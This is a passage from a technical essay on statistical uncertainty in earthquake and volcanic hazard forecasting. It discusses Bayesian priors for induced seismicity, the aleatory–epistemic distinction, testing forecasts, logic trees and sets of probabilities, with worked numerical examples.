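The same amount of injected water caused more than a hundred times as many quakes above magnitude 1 at Basel as in the 2012 injection at Newberry. The ranking of sites can change for larger quakes. If the fitted laws still hold at that size, a quake above magnitude 3 takes about 44,000 cubic metres of water at Basel but 4,600 at Garvin, because large quakes make up a greater share of the quakes at Garvin.

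Broccardo and colleagues give a_fb and b beta distributions, which have a lower and an upper bound and can take many shapes. They suggest setting the bounds from expert opinion and physical principles. For τ, which must be positive but has no obvious upper limit, they use a gamma distribution. They choose the shapes of all three distributions to fit the estimates from the six experiments.

The bounds constrain the posterior more than any other part of this prior, because a beta distribution gives no probability to values outside its bounds and no amount of local data can move the posterior there. Mignan and colleagues list values of b up to 2.2 and values of a_fb from −4.2 to 0.4 when they include earlier studies of geothermal and other hard-rock sites. Experts who looked only at the six experiments could easily have set bounds that excluded values found at real sites.

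The prior treats the three parameters as independent, but the posterior does not have to. Given N quakes at times t₁ to t_N with magnitudes m₁ to m_N, the likelihood is

L(θ) = [λ(t₁) f(m₁ | b) × … × λ(t_N) f(m_N | b)] × e^(−Λ(T))

where θ stands for the three parameters, f(m | b) is the probability density of a magnitude, and Λ(T) is the expected number of quakes over the whole record. The factors in brackets favour parameters that make quakes likely at the times and magnitudes observed. The exponential penalises parameters that predict quakes at other times.

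For Basel, a_fb and b are strongly correlated in the posterior. The number of quakes recorded during injection depends only on a_fb − b m₀, so a higher b needs a higher a_fb to produce the same count. The relaxation time τ does not enter the likelihood until shut-in. Any forecast of post-shut-in quakes made during injection therefore depends on the prior for τ, no matter how many quakes have already been recorded.

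The forecast for a future period averages the Poisson probabilities over the posterior:

P(N = n) = ∫ [Λ(θ)ⁿ e^(−Λ(θ)) / n!] f(θ | data) dθ

Here Λ(θ) is the expected number of quakes in the forecast period for parameters θ. The paper's first Poisson formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent, but this is a misprint, since the later formulas include it. Without the minus sign, the probabilities would add up to more than one (about 55 when Λ = 2).

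In this model, a plug-in forecast that uses the average parameters also differs from the ergodic approximation, although the two agree when the only unknown is a constant rate. Suppose a_fb is equally likely to be −1 or −3. Using the average, −2, gives one quake above magnitude 0 for every 100 cubic metres. Averaging the two rates gives one for every 20, because the higher rate contributes almost all of the average. The plug-in forecast is therefore only a fifth of the number from the full calculation.

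The integral accounts for uncertainty about the parameters a_fb, b and τ, but not about the form of the model. If the rate of quakes is proportional to the flow rate, the expected number during injection depends only on the total volume injected, and slower pumping delays quakes without preventing them. Mignan and colleagues accept that this may be wrong. Operators often reduce the flow to limit quakes, and if that works, the model is incomplete. No choice of prior for the three parameters would reveal such an error before the event.

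### Uncertainty about the population

Broccardo and colleagues call their model hierarchical, but it lacks the third level because the shapes and bounds of its priors are fixed numbers, and only the site's parameters have distributions. Since they fitted the shapes to site estimates and then treated those shapes as known, the method is closer to empirical Bayes.

The spread of the six estimates includes the error in each estimate as well as the real differences among sites, which makes the prior too wide. Treating the fitted shapes as exact makes it too narrow, because six experiments provide little information about a population. The six experiments also cover only five sites, because Newberry appears twice. Basel is one of the five, so the prior for Basel already contains the result of the Basel experiment. A full hierarchical model would estimate the sites and the population together and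 count each site's data only once.

A calculation with a_fb shows how much the third level can matter. Averaging within each pair of stages, the two at KTB and the two at Newberry in 2014, leaves six values with a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Suppose that a_fb is normally distributed across sites. A forecaster who treats the fit as exact expects the seventh site's value to come from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

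The standard deviation itself is very uncertain, however. With six values, a 95 percent interval for it runs from about 0.6 to 2.5. A forecaster who gives both hyperparameters a vague prior, and averages over them, gets a wider curve with heavier tails, Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Since each unit of a_fb is a factor of ten in the number of quakes, the results are as follows:

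| Quakes per cubic metre at the seventh site | Population taken as known | Population uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 times the typical value | 16% | 20% |
| More than 100 times | 2.3% | 6.2% |
| More than 1,000 times | 0.13% | 2.0% |

The third level has little effect on the chance of a moderately active site but multiplies the chance of an extreme one. Frequentists would get the same percentages from a prediction interval for a seventh value. An expert might well reject the last row on physical grounds, since a rate a thousand times the typical one is far above the published range. With so few sites, bounds of this kind provide much of the constraint on the rates that data would otherwise provide.

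The difference shrinks as the number of sites grows. Jia and colleagues compare forecasts that use only the mean values of the hyperparameters with forecasts that average over all their plausible values. They expect the two to be close when there are enough datasets. In the example above, a hundred sites with the same mean and standard deviation would lower the 6.2 percent to about 2.5 percent.

More sites would help only if they resembled the forecaster's own. Mignan and colleagues chose their six experiments because the data were public, and they warn that the selection is biased toward sites with many induced quakes. Most injection wells in the United States cause no quakes that people can feel. In oil and gas fracking, a_fb can be as low as −9.25, more than seven standard deviations below the mean of the six experiments. A prior built from those experiments would greatly overestimate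 the number of quakes at such a well, and a third level fitted to the same six values would do little to correct it.

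## Whether the two kinds of uncertainty are really distinct, and how to test a forecast that contains both

Within a given model, the law of total variance divides a forecast's uncertainty into an aleatory and an epistemic part, but another model of the same site may divide it differently. Forecasters disagree about whether the division reflects anything in the world, and this affects how they test forecasts. Suppose a volcanologist puts the yearly chance of heavy ash at 5 percent, but adds that it could be anywhere from 1 to 13 percent. A critic has to know what those numbers should match before using any record as evidence against them.

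### Only one kind of uncertainty

Strict subjectivists hold that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge, including uncertainty about processes that people call random. De Finetti's slogan was that probability does not exist, by which he meant that it measures what a person believes about dice or volcanoes and is not a property of them. The statistician Dennis Lindley and the physicist Edwin Jaynes took similar positions. Jaynes pointed out that the laws of mechanics determine how a tossed coin lands, so someone who could measure the toss well enough could predict the result.

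In the 1990s, a US committee on seismic hazard told analysts to keep aleatory and epistemic uncertainty strictly apart. It also conceded that de Finetti and other leading thinkers recognise only one kind, and called the division "somewhat arbitrary". The National Academies panel that reviewed its work concluded that the labels are ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is epistemic.

A subjectivist who must state the chance of a single event averages over the candidate models and gives one number. The spread of the models around that average still matters, because it changes the chance of repeated events, as it did for the die from the box, and because a subjectivist needs it to revise the forecast as data arrive. Marzocchi (2023), in *Some thoughts on the testing of seismic hazard models*, therefore goes too far in inferring that, for a subjectivist, only the average has meaning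 and the spread has no value.

The subjectivist attitude to testing is a more serious difficulty. Subjectivists argue that if every model is wrong, testing one model can only confirm what everyone already knew, so it is better to compare several models and see which forecasts best. Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan (2021), in *A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting*, trace this argument to Lindley and Jaynes. They accept it as coherent but object that it leaves no way to validate a model. They also attribute it to Bayesians in general, which is unfair, since George Box, Donald Rubin and Gelman have all proposed ways to check Bayesian models against data.

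### A line that the modeller draws

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen leave the philosophical question open and let the modeller classify uncertainty as epistemic if more work could reduce it and aleatory if not. For example, before a building is constructed, the designer can do nothing about how the strength of its concrete will vary from batch to batch, so that uncertainty is aleatory. Once the building stands, an engineer can drill out samples and test them, so the remaining uncertainty is epistemic.

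Liou and Abrahamson (2023), in *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, take a similar position on earthquakes. They argue that once an analyst has chosen a model, there is no ambiguity about which terms are aleatory and which are epistemic, although many earthquake scientists have concluded that the distinction is arbitrary. Simpler models generally have more aleatory variability because they treat as random what a detailed model would try to explain. Classifying the terms within a model helps an analyst avoid counting an uncertainty twice, but it doesn't settle which model to choose.

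That choice can change a decision. The National Academies panel compared a model in which earthquakes strike at random across a region with one that has an uncertain number of faults in uncertain places. In a simplified version, suppose there is a one in four chance that a hidden fault runs under a site. The chance of strong shaking is 4 percent a year if the fault is there and practically zero if it is not.

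- The regional model gives the site a 1 percent chance a year and has no epistemic uncertainty, so its mean and its median are both 1 percent.
- The fault model also has a mean of 1 percent, but its median is zero and its 90th percentile is 4 percent.

An engineer who designs for the median would prepare for strong shaking under the regional model and for none under the fault model, although both models reflect the same knowledge. Decisions based on other percentiles have the same weakness. Marzocchi and colleagues report, for example, that New Zealand's civil defence ministry has used the 84th percentile of its tsunami hazard estimates as a threshold for action. They defend such rules as a precaution, because two forecasts with the same average can differ greatly in how likely the true value is to exceed a danger level.

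The panel preferred the mean, except when research could change it during the life of a project. In that case, the owner should allow for a change now, because a later increase might push the estimate above a legal limit and force an expensive retrofit, while a decrease would save little. The decision then depends on how much of the uncertainty new knowledge could remove in that time, which is close to the modeller's definition of epistemic uncertainty.

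Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, tested how results change when uncertain inputs are relabelled from epistemic to aleatory or the reverse. Their model calculates the pressure at which a cracked weld in a nuclear plant bursts, and many of its inputs are uncertain. They drew the epistemic inputs in an outer loop and, for each draw, ran through many values of the aleatory inputs in an inner loop. They then moved inputs from one loop to the other and compared results that a plant owner might use, such as the range of estimates for the 5th percentile of the bursting pressure. They concluded that such results are unlikely, in general, to stay the same when the labels change. Pooling all the runs avoids this problem but no longer separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

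Not all engineers accept that the line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is a choice. Li and colleagues (2026) describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer, and they warn that mixing the two can bias an analysis. They say a hierarchical model keeps the two in separate layers. This is a clear way to organise a calculation, but the hidden fault does not fit their definition well. The fault either exists or does not, but the regional model includes its effects as randomness.

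### De Finetti's theorem and sets of comparable events

Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by reference to something outside the model. They use an "experimental concept", which is a set of past and future events that people judge to be exchangeable once they have taken certain explanatory variables into account. The frequency of the event in that set is the aleatory part, and doubt about that frequency is the epistemic part.

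De Finetti's theorem explains why such a set has a frequency at all. Let e be 1 in a year when the ash at a town exceeds some load and 0 in any other year. Suppose a forecaster judges the years to be exchangeable, however far the sequence continues. The theorem then guarantees that there is a distribution p(φ), over values of φ from 0 to 1, for which the probability of any particular sequence of N years with k exceedances is

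P(e₁, …, e_N) = ∫ φᵏ (1 − φ)^(N−k) p(φ) dφ

The expression φᵏ (1 − φ)^(N−k) is the probability of the sequence if every year independently had the same chance φ of an exceedance. The integral averages this probability over the forecaster's opinion about φ, which is also the long-run share of years with an exceedance. For the die from the box, φ is the chance of a six and is either 0.1 or 0.3. The probability of two sixes and then another number is ½ × 0.1² × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3² × 0.7, or 3.6 percent, and it is the same for any other order of those three results.

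De Finetti valued the theorem because it let him do without objective chances, but Marzocchi and Jordan (2017) use it for the opposite purpose in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis*. Once people agree that the years are exchangeable, there is a long-run frequency that a forecast can get right or wrong. Marzocchi and Jordan present this as a bridge between subjectivists, for whom all probabilities are epistemic, and frequentists, for whom all are aleatory. A strict subjectivist could still object that no volcano has an infinite sequence of years, so the frequency is an idealisation.

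The National Academies panel had a different concern, that the theorem shows how to combine the two uncertainties but not how to separate them in practice or what to decide once they are separated. The panel is right, because the theorem applies to any exchangeable set and does not help in choosing one.

Ash fall shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of set. Suppose the record covers 40 years, and ash exceeded the load in four of them, each time in winter, when the wind tends to blow from the volcano towards the town. If the set consists of years, the estimated frequency is 10 percent, and the season of an eruption is part of the chance variation from year to year.

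The forecaster could instead treat winters and summers as two sets and estimate a frequency for each, from records of 4 in 40 winters and 0 in 40 summers. The season no longer counts as chance, since the forecaster always knows which one it is. But the summer frequency is poorly known. By the same reasoning as for a site with no quakes, it could be as high as about 7 percent. The effect of the season has moved from aleatory to epistemic uncertainty, which longer records can reduce, although the volcano itself has not changed. Marzocchi gives a similar example with earthquake shaking and calls all the resulting frequencies correct, since each refers to a different set.

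People still have to choose the set of events, so the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is not wholly objective. But unlike the modeller's choice, the set consists of observable events and is not tied to any one model. A regional model and a fault model can both forecast how many years in a hundred will have strong shaking, and we can test both forecasts against the same record.

The choice also involves assumptions about the process. Treating years as exchangeable makes sense for a volcano whose eruptions usually last less than a year and are mostly more than a year apart. If eruptions lasted several years, a year with heavy ash would make the next more dangerous, and the order of the years would matter. Marzocchi and Jordan (2018), in *Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models*, also consider how to test whether the events in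 a set are exchangeable.

### Testing the whole forecast

Hazard models rely on expert opinion because there are so few observations. Marzocchi and Jordan (2015), in *Experimental Concepts for Testing Seismic Hazard Models*, summarise the objection that a model built on opinions is unscientific because nobody can measure an opinion and so nobody can test the model. They answer by treating the experts' distribution as a claim about a frequency.

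A forecast can fail in a way that neither of its stated uncertainties covers. Marzocchi and Jordan call this an ontological error. To look for one, they assume that the true frequency is a draw from the stated distribution p(φ), and ask how surprising the observed count would be if that were so. The calculation is a frequentist test, but it averages over the epistemic uncertainty:

P(X ≥ k) = ∫ P(X ≥ k | φ) p(φ) dφ

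Here X is the number of exceedances in N trials, and P(X ≥ k | φ) comes from the binomial distribution. If the result is very small, either something improbable has happened or the forecast, including its stated uncertainty, is wrong.

Suppose the forecast is a 5 percent chance of an exceedance each year, and 12 exceedances occur in 100 years. If the forecaster claimed that the frequency was exactly 5 percent, the chance of 12 or more exceedances is only about 0.4 percent, which is low enough to reject the forecast at the usual 5 percent level. If the forecaster instead gave 5 percent as a best guess, the doubt about it might be described by a Beta(2, 38) distribution, which has a mean of 5 percent and a 95 percent probability of lying between about 0.6 and 13.5 percent. The chance of 12 or more exceedances is then about 7.4 percent, which is too high to reject the forecast.

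Marzocchi therefore considers a test of the mean alone too strict, since it can reject a model whose stated uncertainty covers the true frequency. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Workshop on Testing Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis Results* (2015) recommended that analysts test the entire distribution of a hazard estimate as well as its median. But the Beta forecast passes only because it allowed for a true frequency far from 5 percent, and anyone who planned for 5 percent still saw more than twice as many exceedances as expected.

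The forecaster has to state the distribution before using the test data. Updating Beta(2, 38) with 12 exceedances in 100 years gives Beta(14, 126), which has a mean of 10 percent. A count of 12 is unremarkable under that distribution, but only because the forecaster has already used the count to correct the forecast. For this reason, Marzocchi and Jordan prefer to test the original distribution.

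### The cost of a wide distribution

Forecasters can protect themselves from this test by claiming to know very little. The table compares four forecasts for the same 100 years. The third column gives the lowest count high enough to reject each forecast at the 5 percent level.

| Stated distribution of the frequency | Chance of 12 or more | Count needed to reject | Chance of exactly 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
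| Exactly 5% | 0.4% | 10 | 0.3% |
| Beta(2, 38), mean 5% | 7.4% | 14 | 1.9% |
| Beta(1, 19), mean 5% | 11% | 17 | 2.0% |
| All frequencies equally likely, mean 50% | 88% | 96 | 1.0% |

The last forecast is nearly impossible to refute with a high count, but it is also useless to a planner. It passes the test, but does poorly when models are compared, which is the method subjectivists prefer. It gave the actual result only about half the probability that Beta(2, 38) did. For five exceedances, it would have given a probability of 1 percent, against 9 percent from Beta(2, 38). An evaluation needs both testing and comparison, since comparison alone can pick the best of several bad models.

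A longer record from a single site adds little evidence against a wide distribution. If the frequency stayed at 12 percent for thousands of years, the evidence against a forecast of exactly 5 percent would become overwhelming, but the tail probability under Beta(2, 38) would fall only from 7.4 to about 4.3 percent. This is because the site has one true frequency, and 12 percent is only a somewhat unlikely draw from that distribution. To refute a wide distribution convincingly, a critic needs many sites whose frequencies are separate draws.

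But wide intervals are sometimes justified. For *Earthquake forecasting from paleoseismic records*, researchers removed the last earthquake from the geological record of each of 93 fault segments and forecast its date with a 95 percent interval. Forecasts that averaged several models covered the recorded date on 79 segments. Poisson forecasts covered it on 89, with intervals twice as wide on average. Well-calibrated 95 percent intervals should cover about 88 of 93 dates, so by this measure the Poisson forecasts had about the right width and the averaged ones were overconfident, although the paper counts the extra width against the Poisson forecasts.

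Li and colleagues consider a structure with an average strength of 50 and an average load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If those numbers are exact and both quantities follow a normal distribution, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is 0.27 percent. Li and colleagues then allow each mean and standard deviation to lie anywhere within a modest range, such as 45 to 55 for the average strength. The chance of failure then lies between about 0.005 and 2.8 percent, a factor of more than 500. They judge this interval too wide for the analysis to be meaningful. They add that the upper end may be enough to check whether an existing structure is safe, but that designing a new one to that figure could be needlessly expensive.

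### Italian earthquakes and Campi Flegrei

Marzocchi applied tests of this kind to the components of Italy's national seismic hazard model, MPS19, using earthquakes recorded over the past few centuries. He compared eleven models of earthquake rates with the counts in seven zones and in the country as a whole. One model matched the national count well, with a tail probability of 0.40, but its tail probabilities for the northern Apennines and Calabria were both 0.0009. With 88 comparisons, a few low values will occur by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain two this low in one model. The model apparently forecast about the right national total but distributed the earthquakes incorrectly among the zones.

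These were consistency checks, in Marzocchi's terms, because the modellers had used the same historical data to build the models. Validation requires independent data, which are scarce for rare events. Marzocchi also compared MPS19 with its predecessor, MPS04, on about 30 years of measured ground shaking. For peak accelerations expected about once in 50 years, MPS19 gave the observed number of exceedances a probability 65 to 111 times as high as MPS04 did. For those expected once in 475 years, the ratio was between 1 and 3.6, and he concluded that the two models did not differ in skill.

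Modellers can partly make up for short records by using many places at once. Marzocchi chose stations at least 30 kilometres apart so that he could treat their exceedances as roughly independent. But each area has only one history of shaking, and *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* shows that some simulated histories depart far from a hazard map even when the map's assumptions are exactly right. When real shaking is stronger than a map predicted, it is therefore hard to tell whether the map was wrong or the shaking was unusually strong by chance. Short-term forecasts of smaller quakes supply far more data, and *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* uses 597 such quakes.

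Volcanoes are a harder case, and Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan use one to illustrate their framework: Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic caldera next to Naples. Forecasts there mostly use event trees, which divide a disaster into steps. If the chance of an eruption in a year is 1 percent, 30 percent of eruptions are large, and 20 percent of large ones drop heavy ash on a given town, the chance of heavy ash from a large eruption is 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 percent a year. A Bayesian event tree replaces each of these numbers with a distribution based on expert judgement, physical models, and data from this and similar volcanoes. A computer can draw a value for each step, multiply them, and repeat this many times to get a distribution for the final probability.

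Researchers had built five versions of such a tree for ash at Campi Flegrei. The versions differed in how they modelled the spread of the ash, including particle sizes and clumping. Each gave a distribution for the chance that an eruption would drop more than 300 kilograms of ash per square metre. The five distributions overlapped well at many places inside the caldera but disagreed at one reference site. Marzocchi and colleagues infer that each version probably understated its epistemic uncertainty there, because each distribution described only the uncertainty that remained if its own ash model was right, and the choice of model added more uncertainty than that.

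Their remedy was to take the average forecast from each version, weight the five averages, and fit a single beta distribution with the same mean and variance. The two parameters come from

α / (α + β) = mean

α + β = mean × (1 − mean) / variance − 1

For example, averages with a mean of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points would give roughly Beta(2, 38). At Campi Flegrei, the combined distribution was wider than any of the five. But it uses only the average of each version and ignores the spread within each version, which should add to the total variance by the law of total variance. Five versions of one tree may also share mistakes that would not show up as differences between them.

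No one can yet check whether the combined distribution is wide enough. Campi Flegrei last erupted in 1538, so a test on a human timescale is unrealistic. Using records from many towns around the volcano would not help, because one eruption can cover them all with ash, so the records are not independent. Marzocchi and colleagues write that a proper test needs a suitable set of exchangeable events, a forecast that states both kinds of uncertainty, and enough independent data. They say they know of no volcanic case that meets all three conditions.

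They suggest grouping similar volcanoes to get more data. This works only if the volcanoes are exchangeable, which a hierarchical model also assumes when it borrows information from other sites. If the forecast relies on that assumption, a test on the grouped volcanoes would rely on it too.

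## The case against a single probability distribution for what is not known

At Campi Flegrei, researchers represented the disagreement among five ash models as a single probability distribution. Earthquake engineers routinely do much the same with competing models of seismic hazard. Some philosophers and statisticians object that people who know too little to choose a model also know too little to assign each one a probability. In their view, anyone who uses a single precise distribution is claiming to know more than they do.

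### Logic trees

Analysts usually combine models with a logic tree, whose branches are the models that might describe a region and plausible values for their parameters. Each path through the tree is one fully specified model and gives one estimate of the hazard. Experts assign a weight to every branch so that the weights at each fork add up to one, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. The reported hazard is usually the weighted mean of the estimates.

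Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describes a small tree with two models. The first follows the Gutenberg–Richter law with a b-value of 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, and has a weight of 0.6. The second assumes an active fault and has a weight of 0.4. Suppose the region has one quake a year above magnitude 4, so that the law gives 10^(−3b) a year above magnitude 7, and suppose the fault would produce a quake of that size every 200 years on average. If the three b-values have weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the calculation is as follows:

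| Path | Weight | Yearly chance of a quake above magnitude 7 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.20% | 0.036% |
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.10% | 0.024% |
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.05% | 0.009% |
| Active fault | 0.40 | 0.50% | 0.200% |
| Weighted mean | | | 0.27% |

None of the four paths gives 0.27 percent, and about three quarters of that figure comes from the fault model alone.

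Logic trees for nuclear sites often have hundreds or thousands of paths. Bommer (2022), in *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity*, says that a tree should represent the best estimate and the full range of defensible alternatives, and should not be a "beauty contest" of published models or a substitute for collecting data.

The weighted mean follows from the laws of probability only if the paths do not overlap and one of them is right. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, point out that adding models makes the tree more likely to include the right one, but also more likely to count the same idea twice. They also cite the engineer Giuseppe Grandori, who objected that the results of several models are not a random sample of anything, so their mean and spread depend on which models the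 analyst chose.

Logic trees used in practice do omit possibilities. According to *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards*, the Californian earthquake forecast UCERF2 left out ruptures that jump from fault to fault because scientists did not understand them well enough. One reply is to treat a model's weight as the probability that it is the best of those available, rather than the probability that it is true. This makes the weights coherent, but the estimated hazard then depends on which models are listed, and the weights do not account for the possibility that every listed model is badly wrong.

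### Precise weights from imprecise judgements

Zanetti considers three defences of precise weights. The first is that experts can report how uncertain they are even when data are scarce. Zanetti answers that the dispute is about whether the evidence supports a precise degree of belief at all. If an expert cannot give a precise probability for an earthquake, it is hard to see why they could give one for a model of earthquakes, which is a more abstract question.

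The second defence is that the weights are a convenient way to write down vague judgements. Experts on hazard panels often say only that one model is more plausible than another, and someone else turns this into numbers. Zanetti objects that the choice of numbers is partly arbitrary and can raise or lower the estimated hazard. In the tree above, an expert who calls the fault model "possible but less likely" might mean a weight of 0.2, which gives a mean of 0.19 percent a year, or 0.4, which gives 0.27 percent.

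The third defence is that even though experts cannot be precise, a risk analysis must still report their uncertainty. Zanetti agrees, and concludes that the analysis should use a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

A Bayesian can reply that the first argument also applies to sets of probabilities. An expert who cannot say whether a model deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.4 may be equally unable to say whether a set should end at 5 percent or 6 percent. A set therefore requires less precision than a single distribution, but it still requires some.

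### Sets of probabilities ranked by confidence

Zanetti's alternative comes from the decision theorists Brian Hill and Richard Bradley. An expert gives several sets of probabilities for the same event, each contained in the next. For example, the expert may have low confidence that the yearly chance of an eruption is at most 1 percent, but high confidence that it is at most 5 percent. The wider set deserves more confidence because it rules out less. The expert ranks the sets by confidence but does not quantify how much more confidence one deserves than another.

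The more a decision-maker could lose, the wider the set of probabilities they should use. When little is at stake, they can act on a narrow set or even a single best estimate. Hill compares this to relying on 90 percent confidence intervals for minor decisions and 99 percent intervals for major ones. The decision-maker also needs a rule for acting on the set, such as maximin, which is to choose the option with the best result under the least favourable probability in the set.

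Zanetti's approach also changes what the experts judge. In a logic tree, they weight models and parameters, and may not foresee how those weights affect the final hazard. Zanetti would show them the data and the models' results, and ask directly how confident they are in each value of the final frequency.

Climate scientists already judge likelihood and confidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a likelihood scale, on which "very likely" means a probability of 90 to 100 percent, and a confidence scale. Under the panel's guidance, authors should not read confidence levels as probabilities. Marzocchi and Montanari (2026), in *Uncertainties in natural systems may be uncomfortable, but ignoring them would be absurd*, call this a step in the right direction, but they note criticism that the panel defines likelihood imprecisely.

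### The Italian hazard map

Zanetti applies the approach to MPS19, the Italian hazard model, using its estimates of how many magnitude 4.5 earthquakes occur in Italy each year. Most of the eleven models give between four and eight, but the full range is from about three to about 17. The weighted mean is 5.7, with 38 percent of the weight on models that give less and 62 percent on those that give more.

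The experts gave their highest scores to two models, with estimates of 4.75 and 6.1 a year. Zanetti represents their view as a ranking with two centres, one around each estimate. On this reading, the experts think the true figure is close to one or the other, and have less confidence in values between them, such as 5.4. The weighted mean is a single number, so it does not show this split.

The example shows that an average can fall where few experts would put the answer, but the ranking has problems. The two favourites received only 44 percent of the experts' scores, so most of the support went to the other nine models. Zanetti says the panel holds "either 4.75 or 6.1" with high confidence, but in Hill's scheme such a narrow set should have low confidence. Ranking the models by how well they fitted data also gives a different order, with estimates of 6.2 and 7 at its centre.

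Earthquakes of this size are also common enough to test the two estimates against data. If quakes were independent, about thirty years of records would distinguish a rate of 4.75 from one of 6.1, with roughly a 5 percent chance of error either way. The case for avoiding weights is stronger for earthquakes so rare that centuries of records could not distinguish between competing estimates.

### Probability boxes

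A probability box, or p-box, gives an upper and a lower bound on the probability of every outcome. The simplest kind comes from a model whose parameter is known only to lie within an interval. Suppose a site averages between 0.05 and 0.3 quakes a day, and nobody is willing to say which values in that range are more probable. The Poisson formula then puts the chance of at least one quake in the next five days between 22 and 78 percent, and the chance of three or more between 0.2 and 19 percent. On a graph, the slope of the two bounding curves shows the aleatory uncertainty and the gap between them shows the epistemic uncertainty.

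Raices Cruz, Troffaes and Sahlin, in *A suggestion for the quantification of precise and bounded probability*, argue that describing an unknown quantity only by an interval is hard to justify when there are data to learn from. The interval rules out values outside it and omits any evidence that some values inside it are more probable than others.

The interval does not narrow after a long quiet spell, because it has no probabilities for Bayes' rule to revise. A site with 0.3 quakes a day, the top of the interval, would have about one chance in ten trillion of staying quiet for a hundred days. Yet after a hundred quiet days, the upper bound on the chance of a quake in the next five is still 78 percent. The gamma prior used earlier for a new site, with a mean of 0.2 quakes a day and the weight of ten days of records, would give a chance of 8.5 percent. An analyst could draw a new interval from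 the data, but would need a further rule, such as a confidence interval, and the new bounds would no longer be certain.

### Bayesian replies

Bayesians can meet much of the criticism by varying the prior to see whether the answer changes. The table below does this for the chance of at least one quake in the next five days. All three priors have the weight of ten days of records but assume different average rates.

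| Local record | Prior mean 0.05 a day | Prior mean 0.2 a day | Prior mean 0.5 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 56% | 87% |
| 5 days, no quakes | 13% | 44% | 76% |
| 90 days, 18 quakes | 59% | 62% | 67% |

In the first two rows, the forecast depends mostly on the prior, and a forecaster who reported only the middle column would hide that. After 90 days the choice of prior matters much less.

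Raices Cruz and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range. They use robust Bayesian analysis, which updates every prior in a set and gives the bounds of the resulting posteriors. This produces a set of probabilities, as the critics want, but the set can be updated with data. The method is older than their paper, which shows how food-safety assessors could use it. European guidance already allows those assessors to give either a precise probability or a range.

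The set of priors must not be too broad, however. If it includes a prior with a mean of 0.05 quakes a day and the weight of ten thousand days of records, 18 quakes in 90 days would raise that mean only to 0.051. An interval is the extreme case because it is equivalent to the set of all priors on that interval, including priors that put all their probability on a single rate, which no data can change. To learn from a short record, a forecaster has to exclude priors that the record would barely change, which requires judgement about how much the prior should weigh.

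Analysts can also update logic-tree weights as new data arrive. Suppose a century passes in the region above without a quake over magnitude 7. If each path describes a Poisson process, the chance of this is 61 percent under the fault model and between 82 and 95 percent under the others. Bayes' rule lowers the weight of the fault model from 40 to 31 percent, and the mean hazard from 0.27 to 0.23 percent a year. Zanetti's ranking has no comparable rule, so the panel would have to rank the frequencies again using the new record. But Zanetti notes that analysts rarely update their weights in practice.

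### What a decision needs

Suppose a quake above magnitude 7 would cost the owner of a plant 200 million euros, and reinforcing the plant would prevent the loss for 0.4 million a year. If φ is the yearly chance of the quake and L is the loss, the expected loss is

E[φ × L] = L × E[φ]

because L is fixed. Only the mean chance matters. With the tree's 0.27 percent, the expected loss is 0.54 million a year, so reinforcement is worth the money. It would be equally worthwhile if every expert agreed on exactly 0.27 percent.

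If reinforcement cost 0.8 million a year, an owner who relied on the mean would not reinforce. An owner who judged the stakes to be high could instead use a set of probabilities that includes the fault model's 0.5 percent. The worst-case expected loss would then be 1 million a year, so an owner following maximin would reinforce. If the weights are right, reinforcing costs 0.26 million a year more than it saves on average. A critic of precise weights would reply that this average is unknown because nobody knows whether the weights are right.

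But maximin makes the decision depend on the most extreme model in the set. In the Italian example, one model gives 17 earthquakes a year, three times the weighted mean. The decision could depend on whether that model is included, no matter how little credence the experts give it.

An owner who can buy information needs more than the mean. Suppose a survey could establish whether the fault is active, and reinforcement again costs 0.4 million a year. If the fault is active, the owner should reinforce. If it is not, the other paths average 0.115 percent, so the expected loss is 0.23 million a year and the owner can skip reinforcement. The average cost, weighted by the probability of each result, falls from 0.4 to about 0.3 million a year, so the survey is worth up to 0.1 million a year. If the experts had all agreed on 0.27 percent, it would be worth nothing. The National Academies panel says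 that rough calculations with bounding assumptions may be enough to decide which research to pay for.

The spread also matters when one error affects many sites. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand plants, far enough apart that no quake damages two of them, and the same path of the tree is right for all of them. If the annual chance of a loss were exactly 0.27 percent at every plant, the insurer would expect 2.7 losses a year, and eight or more would occur in only 0.7 percent of years. With the path unknown, the expected number is still 2.7, but the probability of eight or more is 5.4 percent, nearly all of it from the fault model. The insurer therefore needs much larger reserves.

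### Mean or percentile

Some safety rules use a percentile of the hazard estimates, so their results depend on how widely the estimates are spread. Britain's nuclear regulator expects designers to use the level of shaking for which the 84th percentile of the estimated frequencies is one in 10,000 per year. Bommer warns that an analyst who treats epistemic uncertainty as aleatory will probably underestimate this level. The mean of the estimates would not change, as in the earlier example of the hidden fault.

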